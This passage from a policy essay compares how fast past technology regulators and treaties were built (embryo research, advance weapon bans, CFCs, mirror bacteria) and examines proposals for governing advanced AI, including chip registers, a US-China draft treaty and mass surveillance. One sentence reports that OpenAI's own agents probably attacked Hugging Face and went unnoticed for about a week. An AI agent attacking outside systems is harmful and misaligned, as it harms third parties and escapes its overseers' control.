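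Parliament took another six years to agree on a law. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in an early vote in the House of Commons, and failed only because it ran out of time. Doctors and scientists responded by setting up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected clinics and gave Parliament a working example of regulation. Parliament passed the law in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began issuing licences in 1991.

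Opponents of the research had to accept it, and in return researchers accepted a criminal penalty for going past 14 days. The limit did not restrict their work for 25 years, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for that long. Two teams came close in 2016, and scientists have pressed for a longer limit ever since. In 2024 the Authority itself proposed 28 days, but the limit has not changed.

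The Authority has been more useful than the 14-day limit. It licenses and inspects clinics, and although its first job was narrow, it had the expertise to advise Parliament on new techniques that Warnock's committee had not considered. One of these was replacing a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, which Parliament legalised under licence in 2015.

### Three weapons banned in advance

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of similar nature". Balloons at the time drifted with the wind, so no army lost a useful weapon. The American delegate, William Crozier, argued against a permanent ban because future aircraft that could be steered might hit targets precisely and shorten wars. The other delegates agreed to limit the ban to five years.

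The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the ban lapsed soon afterwards. When diplomats tried to renew it in 1907, Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan refused to sign. Italy dropped bombs on Libya from an aeroplane in 1911, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War. An expiry clause can end a ban just when it is needed, as happened here: governments had agreed to the ban while the weapon was useless, and it came up for renewal as the weapon was becoming useful.

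The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is still in force. It forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon, or to claim territory in space. Diplomats already knew a good deal about the technology, because the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite ten years earlier and both superpowers had long-range missiles. Those missiles were also the main reason the superpowers could accept the ban on nuclear weapons in space. A bomb in orbit costs more than one in a silo, is harder to maintain, and passes over its target only at certain times.

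The Soviet Union tested and deployed a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, so it could approach from an unexpected direction. American officials decided the tests did not break the Outer Space Treaty, which bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2024, American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for destroying satellites, which Russia denied. No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since the treaty, but nobody inspects satellites before launch to check.

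Of the technologies in this section, blinding lasers came closest to being a weapon that armies wanted. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising one, and the US Army was developing a laser that could damage eyes. That October, governments adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the Pentagon cancelled its project around the same time. The protocol took effect in July 1998. Sandberg reports in *Differential Technology Development* that countries have largely supported it, though they have also built lasers that dazzle people temporarily or disable sensors, which may partly circumvent the protocol.

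Sandberg quotes the Red Cross, which called the ban on blinding lasers the first ban on a militarily interesting weapon before its use in battle since governments outlawed exploding bullets in 1868. (This leaves out the balloon ban, perhaps because Austrian forces had already tried bombing Venice from balloons in 1849.) Of the three cases, the laser ban is the best evidence that an advance ban can stop a weapon, because at least one army gave up a weapon it was developing. But that army gave up little, since the laser blinded soldiers one at a time and the army already had rifles.

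### Whether the bans worked or nobody wanted the technology

Governments find it easiest to ban things they don't want, so advance bans are a biased sample. Suppose they ban 20 technologies, 16 that few people want and four that many people want. Suppose also that 90% of the unwanted technologies and 10% of the wanted ones would have gone unused without a ban. About 15 of the 20 bans would then look successful even if none had any effect.

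Sandberg's survey of past attempts to control technologies suggests that they worked mainly where demand was low. He thinks the bans on human cloning succeeded "simply because the demand for the technology is very low". Governments agreed in 1977 not to use the weather as a weapon, after the United States had tried seeding clouds over Vietnam with poor results, and militarily useful weather control still does not exist. Governments did badly where demand was strong, as with illegal drugs. Decades of effort have not stopped people making and taking them, and chemists have invented new ones to get round the law.

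He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, or when many parties must agree. It is easier to stop research and business than to stop people using the technology, because scientists and companies mostly work in the open and want to stay within the law. Every ban he examined had gaps.

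Low demand may be partly an effect of a ban. Once the laser protocol existed, a company had little reason to spend money on a weapon it could not sell, which could explain the lack of interest that Sandberg observes. Nobody knows what armies would have bought without the protocol, so it is wrong to dismiss every success as a ban on something worthless, but this doesn't remove the bias.

The best test of regulation is a rule against something that many people want and already use. The clearest example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators, air conditioning, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but industry resisted further restrictions. In 1985 British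 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol two years later, weeks before an expedition confirmed that CFCs had caused the hole.

The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments ended nearly all production. Poorer countries received extra time and, from the early 1990s, money. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Compliance has been very good. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other teams traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

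CFCs were in strong demand because they kept food cold and made cheap foam, but other chemicals could do the same. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the replacements and came to support a worldwide rule. The gene-splicing and embryo rules also held despite real demand, and people could get most of what they wanted in another form. A government that wants a weapon for its destructive power may not accept a substitute, which is one reason the Baruch Plan was so much harder to agree on.

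### The campaign against mirror bacteria

Since 2024 scientists have been trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and perhaps plants.

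Two contributors to Think Global Health estimate that mirror bacteria are 10 to 30 years away. Nobody can yet make all the mirror-image parts, or create even an ordinary living bacterium from non-living parts. Both contributors doubt that built-in safeguards would help. A designer could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove that dependence.

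The danger of mirror life is inferred from known biology. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by National University of Singapore researchers, points out that some of the claims cannot be confirmed without creating the organism. The first outside check was by Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety, which agreed with the analysis's key findings (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

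Some of the 38 had spent years working towards mirror life and gave up that goal. The practical loss looks small, which makes this another ban on something few people want. Mirror-image cells might have made useful drugs, because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly and the immune system largely ignores them. But chemists can make such molecules without a living cell, and more than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid. The Carnegie Endowment reports that, by most accounts, the bacteria themselves would have no substantial benefits.

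It is uncertain how many scientists want to create mirror life. Two writers in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still aimed to do so in 2025. But according to a RAND study summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Others might pursue one, the study warns, because they reject the evidence of danger, think they can control the risk or imagine they could control the cell as a weapon.

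Some researchers doubt that it is prudent to call for a moratorium so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Others think the response has been too weak. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused, and the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady says in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that he is disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed. The case for waiting seems weak because a ban would sacrifice so little, provided that it exempts research on mirror molecules.

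Scientists do not agree on where to draw that line, because the methods for making useful molecules are also steps towards the organism. The Singapore paper suggests watching more closely as researchers begin to combine those methods. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) gives less reason to hope that rules can be adjusted along the way. It predicts few reliable early warning signs and says containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. On its page for the study, RAND concludes that the usual practice of managing harms as they appear does not apply.

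International bodies have so far only issued advice on mirror life, and there is no binding treaty on it. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement in 2025 saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

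The strongest rule is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, which bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers must certify that their proposals contain no banned work, and a review body may audit up to a quarter of those certifications each year. A researcher who fails to recognise and report unexpected results of the banned kind can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance, so few of these checks could have been in full use by late 2026.

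Under the policy, institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and according to a footnote, stopping everyone would require new legislation. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or people that the government considers a concern. Sandberg describes a similar rule from 1996, when Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private donors and state governments paid for it instead. Restricting federal funding may work better for mirror life for now, because the scientists expect it to need large-scale investment and few donors would want to pay.

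The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes how scientists voluntarily paused some virus experiments before the American government adopted rules on enhancing pathogens. For mirror bacteria, the funding ban came 19 months after the warning. That was quick, but the ban has hardly been tested, because nobody could have broken it yet.

### How long the rules took

The table compares these cases with the Montreal Protocol and the main bodies and treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. "Real checks" means that someone other than the regulated party examined its activities.

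| Rule or body | First serious warning | Agreement | In force | First real checks | Years from warning to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on bombs from balloons | 1899 | 1899 | 1900 | None | 1 |
| US gene-splicing rules | 1973 | 1975 | 1976 | 1976 | 3 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1957 | 1967 | 1967 | None in orbit | 10 |
| IAEA | 1945 | 1956 | 1957 | 1962 | 12 |
| Ban on blinding lasers | 1986 | 1995 | 1998 | None | 12 |
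| British embryo regulator | 1978 | 1990 | 1991 | 1985 (voluntary), 1991 (legal) | 13 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | 1987 | 1989 | About 1990 | 15 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1925 | 1972 | 1975 | None | 50 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1915 | 1993 | 1997 | 1997 | 82 |
| Mirror bacteria | 2024 | No treaty | No treaty | No treaty | – |

The median for the nine completed cases is 12 years. The first column is the most debatable. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention took 50 years if counted from 1925, when governments banned the use of germ weapons, but seven if counted from 1968, when Britain proposed a separate treaty on them.

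Twelve years overstates how long it takes to set up an institution, because for much of that time nobody was working on one. The Outer Space Treaty took effect 16 months after the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft in June 1966. The American gene-splicing rules also came 16 months after the Asilomar meeting. The Montreal Protocol took effect 25 months after formal negotiations began in December 1986. The IAEA was established three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and carried out its first inspection about five years later. Talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention lasted more than a decade, even though the weapons' effects had been well known since 1915.

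The example build time of three or four years given earlier falls within this range. Most of the delay came before governments wanted an agreement, and extra staff or better drafting would not have shortened that part.

### What made the fastest bodies fast

The quickest weapons inspectorate began work six weeks after it was created. On 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and created a special commission to check, with the IAEA, that it did. The first inspection team was in Iraq by the middle of May.

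The Council did not have to negotiate a treaty, because the UN Charter had given it what was in effect a standby power to bind members since 1945. Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions that would last until it complied, and none of the five permanent members was willing to use its veto to protect it. Governments lent experts who could already recognize a weapons plant. But the danger was not new, since UN investigators had confirmed Iraqi gas attacks in 1984, seven years before the inspectors arrived.

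Despite this speed, Iraq obstructed the inspectors until they left in 1998. In June 1991, its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to stop trucks carrying uranium-enrichment equipment. The method also can't be used against the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies.

Existing staff can help carry out a new treaty, even one between equal powers. The United States set up an inspection agency in 1988 for a treaty on medium-range missiles. It later used the same agency for inspections under START I, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The agency's staff already knew how to train inspectors and escort foreign ones, so the second treaty did not need a new organisation.

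Britain set up its AI Safety Institute quickly because ministers already had the money and needed nobody's consent. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. By November it had become a permanent institute, and in May 2024 it published its first results from testing models. The government recruited staff from AI companies and universities. Parliament did not have to pass a law because the institute received no legal powers, which also meant it could test only what the companies let it test.

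Neither the inspectors in Iraq nor the AI Safety Institute had to seek agreement, the inspectors because their legal authority was already decades old and the institute because it had no authority over anyone. None of these cases combined a fast start with new powers over a party that was free to refuse.

### Build times and the warning interval

For dangerous abilities in AI systems, the warning interval has been roughly four to eight months when developers report promptly. Six weeks is well within that interval. The British institute's seven months from announcement to launch barely fits, and its thirteen months to published results does not. Every negotiated rule in the table took longer than eight months to come into force, even counting from the start of serious talks, with the possible exception of the balloon ban, which created no body and lapsed after five years.

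There is far more warning for mirror bacteria. If the scientists are right that they are at least ten years away, the interval runs until the end of 2034 or later. A treaty that took the median 12 years would arrive in 2036, slightly after the earliest date but before most of the range. Two of the ten years have passed, and if AI made the remaining work go ten times as fast, the other eight would shrink to about ten months. That is an extreme assumption for a field that depends on laboratory work, but The Straits Times notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects a sufficiently powerful AI model to shorten the time considerably. In 2026, researchers in Minnesota used non-living chemicals to assemble a cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, or even fully alive, but it brought one of the missing steps closer.

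Nine completed cases are too few to support a statistical claim, and they were chosen because they are well known. The table leaves out most agreements that failed, such as the Baruch Plan. Including them would make the typical build time longer, or infinite if most attempts failed. The sample is also biased the other way, because governments often took years over these rules when they saw no reason to hurry. A visible emergency might make them act much faster, as it did over Iraq. Several cases also depended on the same two superpowers, so they are not really independent.

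The sample offers the least evidence about the danger that worries Bostrom most, small groups making a cheap weapon that some of them badly want, because none of these rules had to prevent it. Sandberg's patterns suggest that such a rule would fail, and he expects somebody to develop "lightweight" deadly technologies sooner or later despite any ban. He therefore puts more hope in speeding up protective technologies so that they are ready first.

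## What a regulatory body would need in order to work

Protective technologies can be ready first only if somebody has foreseen the danger. Otherwise a regulatory body has to notice the dangerous innovation, judge how serious it is and limit access before many people can use it. Then it has to check that people comply, deal with those who don't, and change or drop its rules as the technology develops. The table shows what each task requires. The speeds are illustrative, but a body that met them could restrict a new technology well within four months, the low end of the earlier estimate of the warning interval for AI systems.

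| Task | Legal power | Information | Staff | Speed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Make laboratories and companies report dangerous results of any kind | Confidential reports, test results, unusual orders | Duty officers, scientists with broad knowledge | Days | Nobody who knows about the danger reports it |
| Judge | Demand data and a copy of the technology | Tests, estimates of how many people could use it | Specialists on call, testing teams | Two weeks | Too many false alarms, or experts who wait for certainty |
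| Restrict | Suspend sales, publication or computing for a fixed time | Lists of makers, sellers and owners | Lawyers, supply-chain experts | Days | The technology needs nothing scarce |
| Verify | Enter sites, read records, question staff | Registers, remote monitoring, intelligence | Inspectors, auditors, engineers | A day for access, weeks for a full check | The inspected party hides evidence or blocks access |
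| Respond | Fine, seize or close; call for sanctions abroad | Evidence that will convince others | Prosecutors, diplomats | Days to weeks | The offender is too powerful to punish |
| Revise or end | Change technical limits, let rules lapse | New tests, costs to legitimate users | Independent reviewers | One to three months | Rules fall behind the technology or outlast the danger |

A national regulator could hold all these powers within its own borders, but an international body would depend on its members for most of them because it would have no police.

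### Noticing dangers that nobody foresaw

Regulators usually work from lists of controlled substances and equipment, but no list can include a weapon that nobody has imagined. A duty to report discoveries would therefore have to depend on what they let people do. For example, the law could require anyone who finds a much easier way to kill large numbers of people to tell the regulator privately before publishing. In the "easy nukes" story, such a law would have given Szilard someone to tell other than his colleagues.

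Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include a reporting channel of this kind in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Under their draft, each country would set up a secure way to report "inadvertent discoveries", research results that cross the treaty's limits by accident. Confidentiality contracts would not bind whistleblowers, and member countries would offer them and their families asylum. Nuclear safeguards give informants no comparable protection against their own governments.

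A duty to report achieves nothing if the people involved don't recognise the danger. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The regulatory body therefore needs its own sources of information, such as early access to new AI models and records of unusual DNA orders. It could also employ scientists to search new research for dangerous uses. A leak of their findings could cause a disaster, which is a reason to keep the team small.

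### Judging a report quickly

Most reports would be false alarms. Suppose a body receives 1,000 reports a year, five of which concern something dangerous. Suppose also that its experts recognise 90% of the real dangers and wrongly judge 5% of the harmless discoveries to be dangerous. They would call for about 54 restrictions a year, of which four or five would be justified. If a separate group with the same accuracy reviewed those 54 cases, it would uphold six or seven, about four of them correctly.

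The second review removes nearly all the false alarms, but the two together miss about one real danger in five. Reviewers who shared blind spots would do worse. The body could therefore impose a short restriction after the first review and a longer one only after the second. It couldn't wait for the best evidence, since the Active Site trial took over a year.

Ho and colleagues consider a Commission on Frontier AI, in which scientists from many countries would try to agree on the risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. One recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Governments and scientists review the IPCC's key documents line by line. This process gives the conclusions authority, but Ho and colleagues think AI may be moving fast enough to need smaller, less formal panels. They also want to keep the experts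 separate from policymakers, who have political and economic reasons to prefer particular answers.

### Restricting knowledge, materials, equipment and computing power

**Knowledge** is the hardest of these to restrict. A 1951 American law lets government agencies forbid patent applicants to publish or even use their inventions. But someone else may make the same discovery, and secrets leak. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 10% with ten people and 63% with 100. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, though even a few weeks' delay could be enough to secure the necessary materials.

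**Materials and equipment** are easier to control if few companies make them. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. He also suggests licences for amateur biologists and background checks on staff in some laboratories. These measures would mostly burden legitimate scientists, who would have to depend on a few suppliers.

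**Computing power** is a good point of control for training advanced AI. Limiting it could also slow the design of a weapon if the work needs many specialised chips, but wouldn't help once the design is finished.

For dangers like "easy nukes", which none of these controls would stop, Bostrom proposes mass surveillance.

### Checking that people comply

The most detailed proposals for verification concern AI chips. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique number and recording each transfer in a register. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors would inspect chips at random. Belfield thinks this would probably be enough, because a large training run needs so many chips.

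Random audits can detect large diversions of chips with relatively few checks, but small diversions require many more. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, auditors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only one chip in 10,000 is missing, they have to check about 30,000 to have the same chance.

Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the signal gets there and back within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. Another kind of coded message could show whether a chip was busy without revealing what it was doing. Belfield also describes chips that would slow down or stop unless the authorities kept renewing a digital certificate.

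Scher and colleagues doubt that current technology is secure enough for this, since chip owners could probably bypass it. Until better methods exist, they would station inspectors in data centres or switch the chips off. Physical inspection could expose secrets, and Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

A register could also keep track of DNA synthesis machines. It would be much less useful for bacteria, which multiply.

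### MacAskill's convention

In a note that Forethought describes as work in progress, MacAskill proposes a single emergency convention to govern an intelligence explosion, his term for a rapid transition. A panel of leading experts would decide when the explosion had begun, guided by measures of AI ability, investment and economic growth. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month from that moment. Other countries could send delegates to the convention if they also paused, let others verify the pause, and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing AI models.

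The delegates would draft treaties on AI and on problems with little or no regulation. These include new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and the survival of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill thinks the United States would probably still make the final decisions, because it would be unlikely to accept anything else.

The panel should act before AI becomes seriously dangerous and before one country is so far ahead that others have lost their bargaining power. But it should wait until politicians can see what is coming and AI can help with the work. There may be no moment that meets all these conditions, especially if politicians take notice only after an accident.

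MacAskill answers several objections himself:

- **The leader has no reason to stop.** He replies that a pause would make other countries less likely to steal American models, cut off essential supplies or attack first. American politicians might also fear what an intelligence explosion would do to their own power.
- **A rival might catch up.** He expects the leader to be more than a month ahead but admits that the plan could fail if it isn't. The lag of four to eight months for open-weight models, most of them Chinese, suggests that the United States could afford a month. American companies may be closer to each other, but they would all have to stop.
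- **The month may come too late.** He thinks an explosion lasting only days or weeks is very unlikely. Governments could also agree to start the pause automatically, before the delegates arrived.
- **The winner could ignore the treaties.** He replies that the United States might honour them anyway, or could agree that an international project would carry out further AI development.
- **Grand international plans tend to fail.** He concedes that the League of Nations and the United Nations have been weak, but points to narrower successes such as the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

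The reply about honouring the treaties is the least convincing, since a country with overwhelming power could also leave an international project. A reader commenting on the note raises another problem, that the panel might declare an explosion that never comes. He also thinks some countries would make larger concessions because they expect never to have to honour them. This could help the negotiations, but these countries might try to back out once the panel acted.

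A month is also very little time to negotiate treaties. The conference that completed the United Nations Charter in 1945 took two months, although the great powers had agreed on much of the text the year before. The convention could finish treaties that diplomats had already drafted, but it could hardly write them from scratch. MacAskill hopes that a planned convention would encourage people to prepare drafts in advance, and he would let the delegates extend the convention. Even finished treaties would need inspectors, laboratories and national laws. The plan covers judging a danger and imposing the first restriction, but leaves most of the other tasks to bodies that would have to exist already.

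MacAskill thinks the best alternative to the convention is to regulate each problem as soon as possible. He prefers the convention because governments will know more later, but he thinks the two are compatible. A standing body for biological risks, for example, could start work now and give the convention an institution to build on.

### Agencies with something to offer

Belfield's plan would build on national regulation. Companies would notify their government before a very large training run, and later would have to submit a risk assessment and perhaps get permission. Regulators would audit data centres and could delay the release of a model that failed independent tests. An International AI Agency would set common standards, check compliance and help poorer countries benefit from AI.

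Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Belfield argues that this incentive would last because chips quickly become outdated, so no country could stockpile enough to stay competitive. The agreement would need active support from only a few producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. His fourth institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out the largest training runs in secure facilities.

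Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, American controls on chip exports, and fears of Chinese spying. This is a serious gap, since China makes most of the leading open-weight models. He also accepts that withholding chips encourages smuggling and gives other countries a reason to make their own chips or train models with fewer of them.

Ho and colleagues offer a wider choice of incentives. Besides the scientific commission, they describe an organisation that would set and perhaps enforce safety standards, a partnership to share advanced AI with countries that lack it, and a joint project for safety research. Countries could get access to the shared AI in return for accepting the standards. Members could also refuse to import AI from countries without certification, as many countries refuse flights from places that don't meet international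 aviation standards. But a shared model might also help someone make a weapon. They also say that a small group of countries can act faster, but may find it harder to persuade others to join later.

### A draft treaty run by two powers

The draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further and limits the number of calculations used to train a model. Countries would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations, a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre, and smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

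Within 120 days, countries would also move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. The rule on chips would therefore make it difficult to secretly break the rule on training.

Better software would weaken both rules. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of calculations needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 calculations today would need about 10^22 in a little over four years, and the same 16 chips could train it in a week. The draft therefore bans conducting, funding, teaching or publishing research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues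 estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of and interview. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a few people working on a different approach to AI might escape notice.

An executive council would run the treaty, at first with only the United States and China as members. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto its technical staff. The earlier web version would instead have set up an International Superintelligence Agency that included a conference of all member countries (*Article III*). The later draft relies more on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to check compliance.

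This arrangement is more realistic, but the United States or China could block an inspection of itself, because the council needs both members' consent to order a surprise inspection. Once the council ordered one, the country concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Blocking an inspection would arouse suspicion, and the two countries could still spy on each other, but neither could count on seeing inside the other's secret sites.

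Even the rules for ending the ban make it hard to lift. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and governments can control misuse. They expect this might take decades. Since the council's decisions must be unanimous, either power could keep the ban in place even if the other thought it was no longer needed.

### What happens when a major power refuses

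The hardest test of any design is a powerful country that won't cooperate.

| Design | Who decides | What inspectors or members check | If a major power refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | Experts start it; the United States probably has the final say | Whether other countries have paused | Without China, the United States still pauses; without the United States, there is no convention |
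| Belfield's institutions | National regulators and an agency made up mainly of American allies | Training runs, data centres and chips | Members withhold advanced chips |
| Standards organisation (Ho and colleagues) | Member countries, possibly with industry and experts | Anything from self-reports to data centres | Members could withhold AI or chips, or refuse imports |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China | Chips, training runs and researchers | Without either of them, the plan fails; against others, sanctions and possibly force |

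Scher and colleagues would let members sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort, even in countries that had never signed the treaty. They argue that the danger of superintelligence would make this self-defence. The threat might deter a small country, but an attack on a nuclear power could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent. Members could also attack a country because of faulty intelligence. Under Article XV of the earlier version, a country leaving the treaty had to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, and the remaining members could still use force against it.

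None of these designs could compel the United States or China, so both would have to believe that joining would make them safer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to join, and they propose starting with small steps such as sharing information.

An agreement on biological weapons would need far more members than one on AI. Training the best AI takes resources that few countries have, so an agreement among those few would cover most of the danger for a while. A pathogen, however, could come from a single laboratory anywhere. Bostrom compares a country that failed to control such a technology, even if it was otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates. A biological agreement would therefore also have to help poorer governments pay for enforcement.

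### A worked example

Suppose a company develops software and a laboratory machine that together let people with little training do a dangerous biological task that used to require a specialist. The company has sold 40 machines to trial customers but has not released the software to the public. Its country already has a regulator with trained staff and a narrow standby power. The times below are illustrative.

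| Step | Time taken | Day completed |
|---|---|---|
| An employee notices the danger and reports it | – | 0 |
| A duty officer contacts the company, which agrees to delay the release | 1 day | 1 |
| Two teams separately test the tool on a harmless task | 9 days | 10 |
| A panel hears from the company and decides | 2 days | 12 |
| A judge approves a restriction lasting 90 days | 1 day | 13 |
| The company stops sales and disables the software | 1 day | 14 |
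| Inspectors find the machines already sold | 3 weeks | 35 |
| Other countries with similar manufacturers impose the same restriction | 6 weeks | 56 |
| Legislators renew, change or end the restriction | Until it expires | 103 |

The restriction starts two weeks after the report, and the main suppliers are under control within two months. In the earlier example, a regulator with only staff or only a law would still have had 18 months of work to do.

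Suppose one of the machines is in a foreign laboratory and the government there denies it. Under the deadlines Scher and colleagues wrote for AI, that government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. After the council ordered an inspection, the government would have 24 hours to open the site. Inspectors could therefore arrive in about six days, plus however long the council took to agree. If the council never agreed, the regulator would have to rely on diplomacy or on the company's ability to disable the machine remotely.

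The process would also be much less effective if the company had published the software before anyone noticed the danger, because copies could have spread widely by the second day. The regulator could still stop sales of the machine, but if the software worked with ordinary equipment, the regulator would have to concentrate on controlling orders for DNA and other materials.

The 90-day limit is too short for a full laboratory trial of how much the tool helps novices, which would take even a permanent team about six months. If the trial began on day 10, it would finish around day 190, so legislators would have to renew the restriction once without the results. If they were wrong, a harmless product would stay off the market for six months. Compensating companies in such cases would be fair and would also make them more willing to report their own discoveries.

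### How the body could become dangerous

A body that can stop research and close companies could do a lot of harm. One danger is capture, where the people it regulates, or another interest group, come to control it. AI companies employ many of the experts a regulator would need, and might persuade it to write rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Capture of a global body would be worse, because people could not move to another country with better rules. Bostrom warns that if an extreme ideology took over a world government, political progress might end for good.

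The council in the draft treaty would give the United States and China some protection from each other, but it would give other countries and researchers little protection if the two agreed to abuse their power. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence is more likely than the treaty to lead to tyranny, since one to ten people might end up controlling the superintelligence. That argument is strong if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. If either condition fails, the world might accept decades of monitoring to avoid a danger that would not have arisen.

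Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. In 1979 the American government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that letting a few experts declare subjects off limits helped keep the arms race going. The government eventually dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such censorship was constitutional. A regulator of dangerous innovations could not publish all its evidence, but it could publish how many restrictions it imposed, how long they lasted and how many turned out to be mistaken.

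Emergency powers also tend to last. In November 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran. By law such an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed this one every year for more than four decades.

### Bostrom's surveillance scheme

Bostrom describes the most extreme form of regulation in a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI examines the recordings for signs that someone is preparing an attack and forwards suspicious ones to officials, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's identities unless an investigation requires them. Bostrom estimates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP.

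Errors would be a bigger obstacle than cost. If AI wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, a population of eight billion would produce 800 million false alarms a year, or 2.2 million a day. If each official reviewed 100 a day, 22,000 officials could handle them. But if they wrongly ordered an arrest in just one case in 1,000, police would arrest 800,000 innocent people a year. If one person in a million were planning an attack, there would be 8,000 real plotters, and police would arrest 100 innocent people a year for every plotter.

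Bostrom notes the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a dictator takes over a surveillance system that is already built. He also notes that people who know they are always being recorded may become afraid to say or do anything unusual. He does not claim that the benefits of surveillance outweigh such harms. Domestic surveillance would not stop governments from attacking each other, and he thinks it could make war between them more likely.

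Such a system makes sense only if a weapon is extremely destructive and its ingredients are widely available. No known technology meets both conditions. Engineered pathogens still require equipment and materials that a regulator can control, and Bostrom himself recommends starting with limited measures, such as tracking these supplies and checking who buys them. The case for building the full system now therefore depends on a weapon that may never exist, while the danger of abuse would begin as soon as the system was built.

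### Key-holders, courts and expiry dates

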